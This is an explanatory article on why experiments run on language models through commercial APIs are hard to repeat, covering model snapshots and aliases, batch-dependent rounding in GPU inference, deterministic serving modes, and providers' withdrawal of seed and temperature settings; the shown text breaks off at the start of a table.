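# Reproducing language-model experiments run through commercial APIs: seeds, model changes and the release of outputs

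## What it means to repeat an experiment run through an API

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and continues it. Researchers in many fields experiment on such models or use them to label documents and grade answers. Many of the models run only on the servers of a company, the provider, which sells access through an application programming interface (API). The researcher's own program sends requests through the API and gets text back. The practice is common. For *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) collected 85 papers with language-model experiments from two software-engineering conferences of 2024, and 69 of them used models from a single provider, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

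A published experiment is more credible if a second team can repeat it. When the experiment was run through an API, the second team does not control the main apparatus, because the provider owns the model and the machines that run it and can change or withdraw them at any time.

In a small invented study, a researcher writes 200 short-answer questions on contract law and sends each one once to a closed-weight model, meaning that the developer does not publish the model's parameters (the numbers set during training, also called weights). A script compares each reply with an answer key and counts 164 right, and the researcher publishes an accuracy of 82%. One pass over all 200 questions is a run, and this study consists of one run. It produces three records, from most to least detailed: the raw outputs (the full text of the 200 replies), the item-level scores (a mark of right or wrong for each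 reply) and an aggregate statistic (the 82%). Which of these records the researcher releases largely determines what a second team can check.

### The path of one request

The researcher's script puts a question and some instructions into a request. One of OpenAI's request formats, described on the reference page *Create chat completion*, requires only the messages and the name of the model. Optional settings include the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, and a limit on the length of the answer.

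On the provider's side, a router passes the request to one of many machines, and safety classifiers may screen it. The serving software wraps the messages in a template that marks who wrote what, then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads the tokens and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The software turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

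pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the next token can only be "void", "valid" or "binding", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, the probability of "void" rises to about 87%. At 0 the formula no longer works, so the software takes the token with the highest score. At any higher temperature it draws a token at random using the probabilities, and a seed is a number that fixes the sequence of these draws. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model computes the next scores from the longer text, until it produces an end marker or reaches the length cap. Each token therefore depends on the ones before it, so if the first draw gives "valid" where "void" was correct, the model will probably go on to give reasons for "valid".

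Before answering, reasoning models generate a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens that the researcher cannot read. OpenAI bills for these tokens as output but does not return them, though the researcher can request a summary on models that support it.

| Step | What the researcher sets | What the researcher sees |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the request | Model name, messages, settings | Everything |
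| Routing, screening and wrapping the request | Nothing | At most a refusal |
| Computing next-token probabilities | Only the input text | On some models, up to 20 candidates per position |
| Choosing each token | Temperature and related settings, where the model accepts them | The chosen tokens of the visible answer |
| Generating hidden reasoning | On some models, the level of effort | A token count and sometimes a summary |
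| Returning the answer | A cap on length | The text, the token counts and the reason generation stopped |

The qualifications in the table matter in practice. According to an error message in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, token probabilities are not available for reasoning models. According to another, in the thread *GPT-5 models*, the only temperature allowed is the default of 1.

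The hidden steps can also change while the researcher's request stays the same. According to *Model IDs and versioning*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the weights behind a model name stay fixed, but the router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic may change, occasionally causing minor differences in behaviour. In February 2026 OpenAI announced in its *Changelog* that it had reworked the software serving GPT-5.2, making the model about 40% faster without changing its weights. Even without these updates, the same request can return different text, partly because of how the hardware does its arithmetic.

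### What a model name refers to

A team repeating an experiment can request the original model only by name. Some names refer to a snapshot, a version that the provider says it will not change. Others are aliases, which the provider may point to a newer snapshot. On its *GPT-6 Astra* page, OpenAI describes snapshots as a way to lock in one version of the model so that its behaviour stays consistent.

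A model's name alone does not show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or is an alias that can move to another model. The only snapshot of GPT-6 Astra on that page is `gpt-6-astra`, without a date. At Anthropic, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version, while the similar-looking `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a fixed snapshot. OpenAI's `gpt-5.6` is an alias for `gpt-5.6-sol`. Its `chat-latest` follows whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI introduced that name on 5 May 2026 and had moved it to a new model three times by 6 August. Had the invented study used `chat-latest` in May, a second team running the same script in August would have queried a different model, and no error message would have warned them. Using a snapshot avoids this problem, but researchers must trust the provider to keep it unchanged. Angermeir and colleagues note that nobody has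 yet clearly shown how far OpenAI keeps its promise of stable snapshots.

An answer from a consumer app is weak evidence of what the API would have returned, because it is even harder to know which model and input produced it. When OpenAI began to bring GPT-5.6 Sol to ChatGPT in July 2026, eligible paying customers got it but free users did not, so two people who typed the same question on the same day could reach different models. Apps also add text to what the user types. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, point out that ChatGPT and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot use the same underlying models but give substantially different outputs, because Copilot automatically adds material from the user's project.

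Anyone can download, store and run an open-weight model's parameters under the model's licence. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) used only such models so that others could deploy the identical version. Baltes and colleagues suggest that researchers who host a model themselves report its exact tag and a checksum, a short code computed from the model file and used to detect any change to it. Another team with suitable hardware can then start the same model with one command, but the outputs do not always match.

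A model run through an API can still have open weights, since many companies host open-weight models and sell access to them. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026), a study of language-model agents in process control, used a hosted open-weight model and offers two ways to repeat the work: send the requests to the same host, or download the weights, run them locally and change the address in the script. Outside researchers can't run closed-weight models locally, so *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gives language models a graduate economics exam, studies the model as deployed, meaning whatever an ordinary customer reaches through the same gateway. That choice is sensible, but if the service changes later, a second team will be measuring something different, and the original result will describe only the earlier service.

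### Why the standard definitions fit badly

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results another team has confirmed, and its definitions are a common reference point. A different team reproduces a result by obtaining it with the same procedure and measuring system under the same operating conditions, which for computational work means using the original author's artefacts, such as code and data. A different team replicates a result by obtaining it with a different measuring system, using artefacts it developed completely independently. Both definitions require agreement "with stated precision". ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) announced that it was swapping the two words to match usage in other sciences, so a "replicated" badge from before the change corresponds to a "reproduced" badge now.

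In the invented study, the measuring system is the model and the software around it. The researcher can give a second team the questions and script, but not the model, which the researcher never had. No one outside the provider can confirm that the operating conditions are the same. Sending the requests again therefore does not meet the ACM definition of reproduction. It is not replication either, because the second team uses the first team's prompts and code. Angermeir and colleagues, who repeated studies that used OpenAI's models, said that neither definition applied because of changes to the models and imperfect replication packages, and they used the two words interchangeably. The definitions also require results to agree within a stated precision. If the first team reports 82% from a single run with no margin, the definitions give no way to decide whether a later 79% agrees with it.

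Other disciplines define reproducibility and replicability differently. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, base their definitions on what stays constant. For them, replicability means the same results from the same data, code and model, which is close to what the ACM calls reproducibility. Reproducibility means similar findings from the same model on new data, and robustness means similar findings from other models, versions or prompts on the same data.

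People also disagree about how strict a repetition has to be. *FIKA-Bench* (2026), an evaluation that relies partly on closed models, answers "No" to a checklist question about reproducibility, giving the reason that bit-for-bit repetition can depend on the state of outside services. The checklist's own guidance is more lenient and, for closed models, accepts any way for other researchers to reproduce or verify the results. It is easier to judge a study by what a second team would do. The three main possibilities are to recompute the numbers from stored outputs, send the requests again, or test the claim on other models.

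### Recomputing the published numbers

To recompute the result, the second team runs the scoring script over the 200 stored replies and checks whether it marks 164 as correct. The team needs the raw outputs, the answer key and the script, but no access to the model. If it has only the item-level scores, it can redo the averages and the statistical tests but not the marking.

*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas written by language models, follows this approach. Its repository holds every raw API response, and all the analysis scripts read from those frozen files, so the analysis gives the same result each time even though the closed models might not. The documented seeds control the construction of the benchmark and the resampling in the statistics, but not the random draws inside the providers' systems. When another language model judges the outputs, the archive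 also has to include that model's verdicts, or the second team would have to send new API requests to recompute anything.

If the recomputed figure differs from the published one, the cause is a problem in the study or its archive, such as a bug, an outdated file or a number miscopied into the paper. Neither chance in the model's answers nor a later change to the model can explain the difference. A match shows that 82% follows from those 200 replies, but not that the model would do as well on another day.

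### Sending the requests again

Resending the requests tests whether the result recurs. This requires a live model under the original snapshot name, the exact prompts, all the settings, and enough money for the requests. In their guidelines, Baltes and colleagues also require the date of the experiment. They cite a finding that shows why the exact prompts matter: formatting alone can shift accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

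Some difference between runs is normal. Suppose the model always gets 150 of the questions right, always gets 22 wrong, and has an independent, even chance of getting each of the other 28 right. Runs will average 164 right answers, with a standard deviation of √(28 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 2.6. A second run with 159 right would be unremarkable, but one with 140 would need an explanation. The first team can estimate this spread only if it makes several runs. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera therefore propose that a replication succeeds when it recovers the same distribution of results, even if the text differs.

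A clear failure to get the same result is hard to interpret. The provider may have changed the serving software or moved an alias to another model. The second team may have lost a line break from the prompt. The original researcher may have made a mistake, so it helps to recompute the result from the stored outputs first to rule out scoring errors. Once the provider retires the model (stops serving it), nobody can resend the requests, so the 82% remains untested rather than refuted.

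### Testing the claim on other models

A second team can also put the questions to other models. It needs the questions, the prompts and the scoring rule, but not the original model or its outputs. The claim being tested must apply to more than one model, so results from other models can't confirm a claim like "This model scored 82%". *Wrong and More Confident* studies a more general question, whether irrelevant material in an exam question misleads a model, and measures the effect with paired versions of each question. Anyone can try those pairs on models built after the study.

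If the effect fails to appear elsewhere, the claim is narrower than it looked, but the original figures may still be accurate. If it does appear, the general claim gains support, but the 82% is still unchecked. The stakes are higher for researchers who use models as instruments, because the labels feed into later statistics. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera show on three datasets that the choice of measurement can change a regression coefficient from positive to negative. They also examine whether different models err on the same items. When models share errors, their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests.

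## Why the same request can return different answers

The same request to the same model often returns different text even at a temperature of 0, when the serving software makes no random draw. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) compared the programs that ChatGPT wrote for the same task at several temperatures, and found that a temperature of 0 reduced the variation without removing it. The cause was still in dispute at the time, and proposed explanations included rounding errors, unreliable calculations on GPUs (the graphics processors that run most language models) and a model design known as mixture of experts.

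### How much hosted models vary at temperature 0

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured the variation between repeated runs on five models accessed through APIs: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3, and Mixtral-8x7B. They tested each model on eight multiple-choice tasks of 100 to 282 questions from two standard benchmarks, both with and without solved examples in the prompt. They ran each of the 80 combinations of model, task and prompt style ten times at temperature 0 with a fixed seed.

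They used two measures of agreement. The stricter one, TARr@10, is the share of questions on which all ten replies match character for character. The looser one, TARa@10, is the share on which the chosen option is the same all ten times, whatever the wording. "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" agree on the looser measure only. The results for GPT-4o with solved examples in the prompt show how much depends on the task:

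| Task | Same text in all ten runs | Same choice in all ten runs | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 36.8% | 99.6% | 100% |
| European history | 9.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Professional accounting | 4.6% | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| College mathematics | 0% | 50.0% | 69.0% |

On the logic puzzles, most replies differed in wording, but a study that scored only the chosen option would have been almost perfectly repeatable. On college mathematics, GPT-4o never produced the same text ten times, and it changed its chosen option at least once on half the questions. Across all the models, longer replies tended to be less stable.

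On some tasks, the highest and lowest accuracy among the ten runs differed by 5 to 15 percentage points. The abstract also gives a much larger gap, of up to 70%, between best and worst possible performance, as does the published version, *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (2025). These two scores are composites of all ten runs, not the results of single runs. A question counts as right in the best possible score if any of the ten replies was right, and in the worst possible score only if all ten were. For Mixtral on college mathematics, the two scores were 75% and 3%.

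Composite scores take the best or worst reply to each question across several runs. After only a few runs, the best and worst composites can be far apart even when the runs' own scores are close. In the invented contract-law study, 28 of the 200 answers are equally likely to be right or wrong, so ten runs would almost certainly include both a right and a wrong reply to nearly all of them. The best composite would score about 89% and the worst about 75%, while the scores of the ten actual runs would typically span about 4 points. For anyone planning to repeat a study, the 15-point difference between actual runs is therefore more relevant than the 70-point gap between composites.

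Atil and colleagues could only speculate about why the answers varied, because they could not see the servers. But when they ran the smaller Llama model on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, the results were deterministic, so the model and the chips could not fully explain the variation.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the scale. The machine rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic:

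(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. The exact sum of 0.1 and 1e20 has 22 digits, but the format holds only about 16, so the 0.1 is lost. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. The example comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. He also added eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

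Language models usually run in much coarser formats. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in bfloat16 (BF16), a common 16-bit format. Just above 1, the numbers BF16 can represent are about 0.0078 apart. If we add 0.0016 to 1, the result rounds back to 1, and the same happens when we then add 0.0027. If we add the two small numbers first, they make 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078.

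A model computes each token's score from many sums of this kind, so adding in a different order changes the scores slightly. The text usually stays the same because the leading token is well ahead of the next, but it changes when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show two runs of one question that produced identical text up to a certain point. In the first run, the next token was "know", with a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". In the second, it was "have", with 46.65% against 46.64% for "know".

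Once two replies differ by one token, the model is continuing two different texts, and the answers diverge. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, sent 350 requests to a small Llama model one at a time, then again at six per second so that the server handled several together. They fixed each reply at 512 tokens. In a sample of 80 requests, the two replies typically shared their first few hundred tokens, and some matched to the end. After the first differing token, however, most pairs differed again almost immediately. The study compared tokens, so a harmless rewording counted as a difference just as a wrong answer did.

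Numerical variation can also change the output at higher temperatures, even with a fixed seed. The seed repeats the random draws, but a draw close to the border between two tokens can select the other one if the probabilities shift. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared several GPUs, models and batch sizes and found that numerical variation had a negligible effect on probabilities near 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8.

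### Why the order depends on other users

Rounding explains why the order of addition matters, but not why the order would change between two identical requests. The usual explanation was concurrency. A GPU runs many calculations at once, and if it adds partial results as its cores finish them, the order depends on which core finishes first. Yuan and colleagues also attributed the order to thread scheduling.

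Thinking Machines Lab showed that atomic adds, GPU instructions that add numbers in order of arrival, do not explain why language models return different answers to the same request. The calculation that produces a model's next token normally contains no atomic adds. Horace He, of the lab, multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time. If a server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would return exactly the same answers.

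To use the hardware efficiently, a server processes requests from different customers together in a batch, and the set of requests in the batch changes from one run to the next. The small GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up the work differently depending on the batch size. A large batch gives each core enough work that it can compute whole sums. With a small batch some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each long sum among several cores and combines the partial totals, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding.

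The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which a customer can neither see nor control. No text passes from one request into another, and in this mechanism only the number and size of the other requests matter, not their content. The problem isn't specific to GPUs, since servers that use other kinds of processor also form batches.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature 0. Each reply was 1,000 tokens long. There were 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct because Queens is part of New York City, so a test that asked only for his birthplace would have recorded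 no variation. The experiment covers one prompt and one model, so the count of 80 may not be typical.

He then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. For matrix multiplication, this meant using one kernel configuration for every batch. For attention, in which the model relates each token to earlier ones, it meant splitting the sum into parts of a fixed size. With 1,000 earlier tokens, the usual software might use four parts of 250 to occupy four cores, and fewer parts when the GPU is busier. The new kernel always uses three parts of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical, which is strong evidence that batch-dependent rounding had caused the differences on that server.

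The deterministic software was slower than the standard software. On a smaller model, 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel. The new matrix multiplication alone was about 20% slower than the standard one.

In mixture-of-experts models, an answer can depend on other users' requests in another way. These models pass each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called "experts". Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) point out in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* that when each expert has a limited capacity, tokens from different inputs compete for places. A token may not reach the expert it would otherwise be sent to because another customer's tokens have filled it. The content of the other requests then affects the result,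 and more precise arithmetic would not prevent this.

Puigcerver and colleagues worked on image models, and not every language model limits the capacity of its experts. Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, yet its replies became identical once the kernels were batch-invariant, so the design alone doesn't make outputs vary. With a closed-weight model, an outsider cannot tell whether the server sets such limits.

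### Hardware and numerical precision

Batch size is one of several conditions that affect rounding. Yuan and colleagues tested three of them together in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025). They ran four open-weight models at temperature 0 in twelve configurations, which combined two types of GPU (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They ran every configuration in BF16 and in two more precise formats, FP16 and FP32. BF16 keeps 7 binary digits after the leading one, FP16 keeps 10 and FP32 keeps 23.

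The effects were largest on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The table gives standard deviations across the twelve configurations. For length, it gives the average over the problems.

| Model | Accuracy in BF16 (points) | Accuracy in FP16 (points) | Accuracy in FP32 (points) | Answer length in BF16 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 |
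| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 |

The "up to 9% variation in accuracy" that the abstract reports for the first model is a standard deviation, though it sounds like the gap between the best and worst configurations. That gap must be at least 17 points for twelve values to have a standard deviation of 9.15 points. However, each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so a few changed answers produce a large standard deviation. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was only 1.04 points.

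Reasoning models are affected more because they write long answers, with many near-ties along the way. In BF16, all of the first model's AIME answers diverged somewhere among the twelve configurations, on average after about 46 tokens of a possible 32,768. In FP32, none of them did. On the hardest of three programming sets, however, 24% of that model's answers still diverged in FP32, although the accuracy varied by less than half a point.

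The separate effects of batch size, GPU model and number of GPUs were less clear. Token probabilities tended to be less stable with smaller batches and on the A100. Using four GPUs instead of two generally made them less stable on the L40S, but not consistently on the A100. None of these patterns appeared reliably in accuracy, because a shift in probability affects the score only if it changes a token and the new token changes the final answer.

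For studies that rely on a single run at temperature 0, Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32, which roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. As a compromise, they offer LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 but calculates in FP32. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged with it.

Although more precise arithmetic makes the differences too small to flip most tokens, some differences remain. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran seven test multiplications through LayerCast on an A100, an L40S and an H100. The three GPUs never all produced the same result, because NVIDIA's software library selects different kernels for different chips. When the researchers used the same order of addition on every chip, all seven results matched exactly.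 Ordinary batch-invariant kernels make results repeatable only within one type of GPU. If a provider runs a model on several types, the answer may therefore depend on which type serves the request.

Cooper and colleagues also found a much simpler cause of variation. The template that wraps messages for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so the prompt changed when tests ran past midnight. This alone produced differences of up to 37.6% in the share of prompts whose answers diverged between GPUs, and it looked like a hardware effect until they fixed the date.

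### Deterministic modes in serving software

The two main open-source programs for serving language models, vLLM and SGLang, adopted batch-invariant kernels after the Thinking Machines article. In late 2026, vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta. It works on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onwards and on some AMD and Intel hardware. The tested models include large mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode, which is off by default. This mode also covers temperatures above 0, where the same request with the same sampling seed should return the same text.

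LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a test of SGLang's deterministic mode with 50 trials per condition. The server returned up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt in normal mode, but only one in deterministic mode. The average slowdown was about 34%, and the developers recommend deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

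Later tests by Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, found that a deterministic mode can still fail when more than the batch size varies. They split prompts into different pieces, reused stored calculations from earlier requests, and compared the scores a model computes while generating a text with those it computes when given the same text as a prompt. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's deterministic mode passed all 784 comparisons with each of two attention kernels. SGLang's mode passed them all with one kernel, but with the other, the scores matched in only 3 of the 384 comparisons between generated text and the same text given as a prompt.

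With Gemma 3 4B, vLLM and SGLang both had mismatches in all four kinds of test. For example, vLLM's deterministic mode matched in 193 of 296 batch-size comparisons with one kernel, compared with 70 in normal mode. Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of tested models, while Llama 3.1 is, which is a good reason to check the list before relying on the mode. The test required every score to match to the last bit, and many mismatches that small would leave the text unchanged. Qin and colleagues wrote their own serving program, which passed every comparison on seven models but is slower than the normal modes of vLLM and SGLang.

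API customers cannot turn on deterministic inference. The server's operator must set it before the server starts, using an environment variable in vLLM or a launch option in SGLang, and it then applies to everyone's requests. Customers can send a seed if the provider accepts one, but the seed does not change how the kernels add numbers.

Providers also have a commercial reason to leave deterministic mode off, because it can slow the server. Gond and colleagues measured a server that produced 845 tokens per second for ten ordinary requests and 931 for eleven. When the eleventh request needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use slower kernels and the rate fell to 415. They suggest that this slowdown may be why operators mostly use deterministic modes for debugging and verification rather than for serving customers.

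The LLM-42 system would let a provider limit the slowdown to requests that must be deterministic. It generates text at full speed, recalculates it in blocks of a fixed size, and goes back to the last matching token when the two results differ. In its developers' tests, more than half of the requests needed no correction. However, *CoRun* (2026), which presents a rival method that pads every batch to a fixed shape, reports that LLM-42 was slower than batch-invariant kernels when every request had to be deterministic, as in a model evaluation.

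Some developers already have the necessary batch-invariant kernels. DeepSeek, according to Qin and colleagues, built them into the software that trains its V4 model. A provider would still have to use such kernels on the servers that answer customers, and accept the loss of speed. Researchers who need identical text can run an open-weight model on their own machine with the deterministic mode on, and keep the GPU type and software version fixed. If they use the same model through a hosting company, the company controls the launch command, even though the weights are public.

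## Seeds, temperature and fingerprints: what providers offered and withdrew

Researchers who wanted repeatable answers from an API used to set the temperature to 0, send a fixed seed, or both. These settings could reduce the variation between runs but did not guarantee identical text. From 2023 OpenAI also returned a system fingerprint, a code for the server configuration that produced each reply. In 2026 Anthropic and Google stopped letting customers choose the temperature on new models. OpenAI now marks its seed and fingerprint as deprecated, meaning developers should not rely on them.

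### What a seed fixes

A seed starts a random-number generator, which produces a repeatable sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each token. In the simplest method, the serving software divides the range from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each candidate token and as long as that token's probability, then picks the token whose segment contains the number.

Suppose tokens A and B each have a probability of 0.500 and the draw is 0.4995. A covers the interval from 0 to 0.500, so the software picks A. On the next run, a different batch size changes the rounding and A's probability comes out as 0.499. B's interval now starts at 0.499, so the software picks B. The seed produced the same draw both times, but the text is different.

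The gap between 0.499 and 0.500 is a thousandth of the line, so a random draw lands in it about once in a thousand tokens. If the border moved that far at every token, a one-token answer would change in 0.1% of repetitions and a 500-token answer in about 39%. Real shifts vary in size, so these figures only illustrate why long answers are harder to repeat.

A seed guarantees the same text only if the probabilities are also the same, as on a researcher's own server in deterministic mode. At temperature 0 the seed has no effect, because no tokens are drawn at random. Even a repeatable run is only one sample. In the invented contract-law study, one working seed might give 164 right answers on every run and another 159, and neither score would be more correct.

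### The seed and the fingerprint at OpenAI

OpenAI introduced the seed parameter and the system fingerprint on 6 November 2023 for two models, `gpt-4-1106-preview` and `gpt-3.5-turbo-1106`. According to OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), developers should send the same seed with the same settings and compare the fingerprints in the replies. If the seed, settings and fingerprints all matched, the outputs would "mostly be identical". The fingerprint identified a combination of model weights, infrastructure and other configuration, and OpenAI expected its updates to change it a few times a year.

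OpenAI's own demonstration of the seed parameter showed its limits. The company asked GPT-3.5 Turbo five times for a short news item about a journey to Mars, with a seed of 123 and a temperature of 0. All five replies had the same fingerprint, but only two had the same text. Of the four distinct versions, three began identically and differed only near the end, while the fourth had a different structure from the start.

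Five earlier requests without a seed had produced more varied replies. However, OpenAI had sent those at a temperature of 0.7, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the seed from that of the temperature. At temperature 0, the seed should have had no effect. The fingerprint was the same in all ten replies, although OpenAI said it changes whenever a customer changes the request parameters.

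Researchers could tell from a new fingerprint that something on OpenAI's side had changed. A matching fingerprint was weaker evidence that conditions were the same, because the number of other customers' requests in a batch can vary under a single configuration. Researchers also could not request an old configuration by its fingerprint.

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, tested the effect of a seed in *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)*. It asked GPT-4o for a story about how the universe began, three times without a seed and three times with a seed of 42, always at a temperature of 0.7. The three unseeded stories all differed. Two of the seeded stories were identical up to the 50-token limit, and the third matched them for the first two sentences and one word. The seed evidently helped, though three short replies are a very small sample. Microsoft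 warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match, and that longer output limits generally make replies less repeatable.

According to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, Google also makes only a best effort to return the same response for a fixed seed, and a small amount of variation remains possible at temperature 0. If the customer sends no seed, Google uses a random one.

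OpenAI's seed parameter never left beta. In June 2026 the company still recommended the seed and fingerprint in its developer guide, *Advanced usage*. By November it had marked both as deprecated in its API reference, without giving a reason or naming a replacement. In the same reference, OpenAI recommends the Responses API, a newer request format, for new projects. A developer in the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reports that the Responses API has no seed setting, so teams lose it as soon as they move their scripts there.

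Another participant in that thread calls the seed a "false promise", because the models compute different token probabilities on every run. That is too harsh for short answers like those in Microsoft's example, but fair for a study that needs identical text. The same participant suggests restricting sampling to the top token. This has the same effect as a temperature of 0, and the output can still change when rounding alters which token is on top.

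### New models without a temperature setting

Besides temperature, many APIs let customers set top_k and top_p, which limit the tokens the software can draw. With top_k, it draws only from the k most probable tokens. With top_p, it counts down from the most probable token until the probabilities add up to a chosen share, and draws only from the tokens it has counted. In Google's example, three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. At a top_p of 0.5, the software can choose either of the first two but not the third.

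Anthropic restricted these settings in steps. Requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, could no longer set both temperature and top_p. Since Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, any non-default temperature, top_p or top_k has produced an error, according to Anthropic. The restriction still applies to Claude Fable 5.2, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* advises developers to omit the settings. Amazon also sells access to Claude, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists exact limits: temperature must be 1.0 or absent, top_p must be 0.99 or absent, and top_k is unavailable.

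Gemini 3.6 Flash, released on 21 July 2026, accepts requests with a custom temperature, top_p or top_k but ignores the values, as does Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Google has announced that later generations will return an error for such requests. In *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash*, Google tells developers to remove all three settings for that newer model.

The temperatures OpenAI allows depend on the model. Its API reference still lists a range from 0 to 2 but warns that newer reasoning models may not support every setting. An error message posted on the company's forum showed that GPT-5 models accept only the default of 1.

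A fixed temperature of 1 brings back variation that a temperature of 0 had removed. In the earlier example, "void" had a probability of about 67% at temperature 1, so the software picks another word in about a third of the runs. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists defaults of temperature 1.0, top_p 0.95 and top_k 64. These settings would not change the odds in the example, because the two most probable words together reach only 91%, which is below the 95% top_p cutoff, so the third word can still be picked.

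The restrictions apply to particular models, so researchers can still set a temperature for Claude Opus 4.6 as long as Anthropic serves it. Old scripts may fail even so, because version 1.0 of Anthropic's Python library no longer defines the three settings and stops with an error if a script passes them. A team repeating a study may therefore need the library version that the original team used. New Claude and Gemini models also reject prefilling, in which the researcher writes the first words of the model's reply, for example to force a bare letter as the answer to a multiple-choice question.

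### The providers' advice and the developers' objections

In their migration guidance, Anthropic and Google suggest substitutes for the settings they removed but don't explain why they removed them. Anthropic recommends guiding the model through the prompt and notes that a temperature of 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs". Google suggests a system instruction (one that applies to the whole conversation) with explicit rules "to improve determinism".

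A stricter prompt can reduce variation between runs. If an instruction allows only "void", "valid" or "binding" as an answer, replies can no longer differ in their wording, and a clear rule may make one option much more probable than the others. But the answer is still sampled, so when two options have similar probabilities, it will still vary from run to run.

In April 2026 a developer complained in the forum thread *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?* that Anthropic should have announced the change in advance instead of making it on the day of release. The developer also asked what could replace temperature 0.

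In a longer protest on Google's forum, *[Constructive Feedback] About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*, an unnamed developer argues that papers need exact settings so that others can repeat the experiments, that researchers run standard benchmarks at particular temperatures, and that safety researchers need to see how a model behaves across a range of temperatures.

The last two arguments are strong. Nobody can now run Gemini 3.6 Flash at the temperature of 0 used in an older benchmark table, or test whether a rare harmful answer becomes more common as the temperature rises. The argument about exact settings is weaker, because Google publishes the fixed values and a second team can no longer choose the wrong temperature by mistake. The post is also wrong that Gemini is the only major API without these controls. Anthropic had already removed them from Claude Opus 4.8, which the post lists as having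 full control.

### When a paper reports a setting that had no effect

The same temperature setting can produce an error on one service and have no effect on another, even for the same model. OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, says in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* that requests to Opus 4.7 that set temperature, top_p or top_k will succeed, but that the settings "will be silently ignored".

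| Model and route | Result of sending a temperature of 0 |
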